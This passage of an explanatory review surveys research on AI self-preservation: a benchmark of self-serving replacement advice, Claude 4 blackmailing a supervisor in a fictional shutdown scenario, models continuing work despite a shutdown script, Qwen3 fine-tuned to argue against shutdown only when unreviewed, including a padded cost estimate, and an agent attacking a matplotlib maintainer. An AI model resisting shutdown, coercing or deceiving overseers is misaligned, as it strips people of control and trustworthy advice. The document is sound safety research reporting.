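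In another version, the deployed system was a known security risk that produced malicious code or unsafe software components more often than the candidate did. The two systems were otherwise equally capable. Of the six models tested, three reversed their advice less often than before and three did so more often. Qwen3-30B-Instruct still reversed its advice in 78.4% of cases.

Reasoning at length before answering reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 54.8% with a medium amount and 37.9% with a lot. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B cut its rate from 85.6% to 41.6%. Reasoning may help a model compare the scores fairly, but it may also help the model recognise the test and give the expected answer. The researchers found that models did recognise the test in some of their reasoning.

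They examined this further by adding a sentence to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B:

| Added to the prompt | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The researchers will compare its answers with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
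| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs with the original prompt, so most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The other version's rate varied less. When instructed in the prompt to accept replacement, that version still reversed its advice in almost a third of the scenarios.

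### Whether role-playing explains the result

The prompts tell a model that it is the deployed system or the candidate, and it may argue for whichever side it is assigned. That alone would produce a high self-preservation rate. The neutral judge doesn't rule this out, because it has no side to represent. A better control would ask the model to speak for the owner of the deployed system, who has an interest in keeping it but isn't an AI facing replacement. If the model were just as biased in that role, concern for its own survival would explain little of the bias.

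Migliarini and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which they told models their actual names and gave them verified benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results. GPT-5.1 also favoured its own successor. These models seem to prefer their own product family. A survival motive alone wouldn't explain this, because any replacement ends the deployed model's use. They may have learned the preference from text about the companies, or their developers may have trained it into them.

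The same test makes Claude Sonnet 4.5's low self-preservation rate look less impressive. In the deployed role, it agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger in 51% to 100% of trials, including challengers with worse results. A model can be consistent because it weighs the evidence fairly or because it gives way to any challenger, and the self-preservation rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Overseers who relied on a model that gives way to any challenger could be advised to replace it with a worse one.

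Biased advice misleads the person who acts on it whether or not the model was role-playing. The distinction matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. If the model is role-playing, a different prompt may remove the bias, but if it has a general goal that it can pursue only while it is running, the bias should reappear wherever it can affect decisions about shutting it down or replacing it.

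The benchmark can't show which of these is true. Nothing in a scenario rewards the model for staying in use, and no one reads its advice and changes their mind. The test therefore shows biased recommendations, but not an incentive or an effect on people. Migliarini and colleagues also warn developers not to train models to score well on it, because that would hide the bias without removing its cause.

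### Putting pressure on the person who decides

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment, led by Aengus Lynch, in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also sometimes resorted to blackmail in such scenarios.

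A threat of this kind works only by changing somebody's decision, unlike cutting a wire. If it succeeds, the supervisor never orders the shutdown, so the model has no order to disobey. The experiment showed that a model would try to influence its overseer this way, but not how well the threat would work, because the supervisor was fictional.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, later investigated why the model had done this. They conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. When Claude 4 acted alone with access to a company's email, it apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters do in such stories.

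Some of their evidence supports this explanation. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of such stories and of documents about Claude's intended character.

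Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways to train the behaviour out. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, which started at 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI was tempted to misbehave but didn't lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of them brought it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from a set one twenty-eighth that size, in which the AI only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas.

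According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. This is a clear improvement, but the results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are weaker evidence of a general change, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models did. The later models had no such training, though some may have been trained on descriptions of the blackmail test, which Anthropic had already published.

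The Next Web also objects that a threat does the same damage whether or not the AI is playing a villain. This is true for the person who receives it, but the cause of the threat matters for the theory of incentives. If a model threatens someone because it is imitating a story, removing the reward for influence from its objective would not stop the behaviour, but better examples might.

### Tests that measure disobedience

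A better-known group of experiments has no human participants. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems to solve. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

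The first prompt didn't include an instruction to allow the shutdown, so the models may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle to their task. When the researchers told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if it couldn't finish its task, and to 2% when they added that this instruction took priority over all others.

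Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models might be responding to conflicting instructions rather than protecting themselves. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the DeepMind team also told three leading models that they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual. The models did not resist even when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace them.

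The reply shows that the original test can't establish that models have a drive for self-preservation, but they may still have one, and clearer instructions may not work in other settings. If a task gives a model a reason to keep running, the model may act on it whenever it lacks a clear instruction to stop.

Neither result is much evidence about whether models try to influence people, because a shutdown script can't be persuaded. GPT-5 resisted shutdown 0% of the time once the prompt told it to allow it, but its chat version still gave self-serving advice in 31.8% of scenarios in Migliarini and colleagues' study. The prompts and model versions differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that developers shouldn't assume a model will give fair advice because it does well on tests of obedience.

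### Models trained to argue for staying on

Two studies from November 2026 used fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) to produce models that argue against shutdown. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to argue against shutting down or replacing AI systems, whether itself or others, when the prompt suggested that nobody would review its answers. When the prompt mentioned review, the model judged the decision on its merits and offered to help with the transition.

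In one of the training examples, a manager at a healthcare software company has decided to cancel an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year, and asks for help with a draft of the announcement. The good answer tidies up the draft, while the bad one rewrites it to put off the decision and adds a claim that engineers would need 8 to 12 extra hours a week to do the tool's work, at a cost of about $180,000 a year.

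The bad answer sounds diligent, but its weekly figures of $3,200 to $4,800 imply that an engineer's time costs $400 an hour. At $100 an hour, the extra work would cost roughly $42,000 to $62,000 a year, and cancelling the tool would save money. The manager would notice this only by checking the arithmetic. The answer contains no threat and doesn't ask anyone to spare the AI, so a search for emotional pleas would miss it.

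Ordinary tests also missed the habit. Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of getting the model to reveal it, such as writing the first words of its answer for it or asking it to continue a text in which it wasn't an assistant. The model showed signs of the habit no more often than a control model that didn't have it.

They then trained both models briefly on 450 examples of openly arguing against shutdown, letting only about 5% of the parameters change. The model that already had the habit learned to argue openly faster than the control did. With too few adjustable parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned to do it, so the difference disappeared.

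An auditor can use this method without knowing which prompt triggers the habit, but has to suspect the habit to write the examples. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They also built the habit into the model themselves, so the experiment shows that a model could hide such behaviour but doesn't show that any commercial model does.

The other study suggests that a developer could create the behaviour by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small training sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that would change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One of their eight target behaviours was resisting shutdown, which included arguing to stay on, trying to delay the decision, bargaining and appealing to the user's guilt. They tested for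 it with 80 prompts, most of which announced a shutdown, pause or replacement.

The search found more than 500 sets, each with about 150 questions and answers, that increased this resistance in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Before training, the model scored below 0.06 for resistance on a scale from 0 to 1. The increases were often modest, and some sets didn't have the same effect when the researchers repeated the training.

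Ye and colleagues also found resistance to shutdown when they weren't looking for it. They chose 64 training sets for a study with human experts, 8 for each target behaviour, and 67% of them increased resistance to shutdown. They believe that the original model often answers questions about its shutdown with a disclaimer or a stock refusal, and that training on these sets makes it more willing to engage. On this account, the training weakened a habit that had kept the model from saying what it otherwise would have said, rather than rewarding it for staying on.

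This fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail, that a model without suitable safety training falls back on what it learned from human writing. Both suggest that language models can plead for their survival without expecting to gain by it. Changing only a model's objective might therefore not prevent such pleas.

### Deployed systems and developers' rules

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. He had no power to shut the agent down, but like the blackmailing model, it tried to change a decision by making it harmful to the person who made it. A single incident can't show how often agents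 do this or what led this one to do it.

The user campaign that brought back GPT-4o had a clearer effect on a company's decision, but nothing suggests that the model organised it. Training on users' ratings could still favour models that people grow attached to. To test this, a developer could train otherwise identical models with and without users' ratings and compare how strongly people object when it withdraws each one.

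Developers have also written rules about influence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published description of how the model should behave, calls for "not attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", meaning the people and organisations Claude answers to. It also says Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. The model that Kane and colleagues trained to argue against shutdown only when nobody would review its answers would break both rules. OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec, but Lynch and colleagues note that Google has not published one for Gemini.

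The rule against manipulation closely resembles the second requirement that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent, and it has similar limits. It covers only attempts to manipulate, so it wouldn't clearly apply to a model that people became attached to as a side effect of its ordinary work. It also wouldn't protect the matplotlib maintainer, who wasn't one of the agent's overseers.
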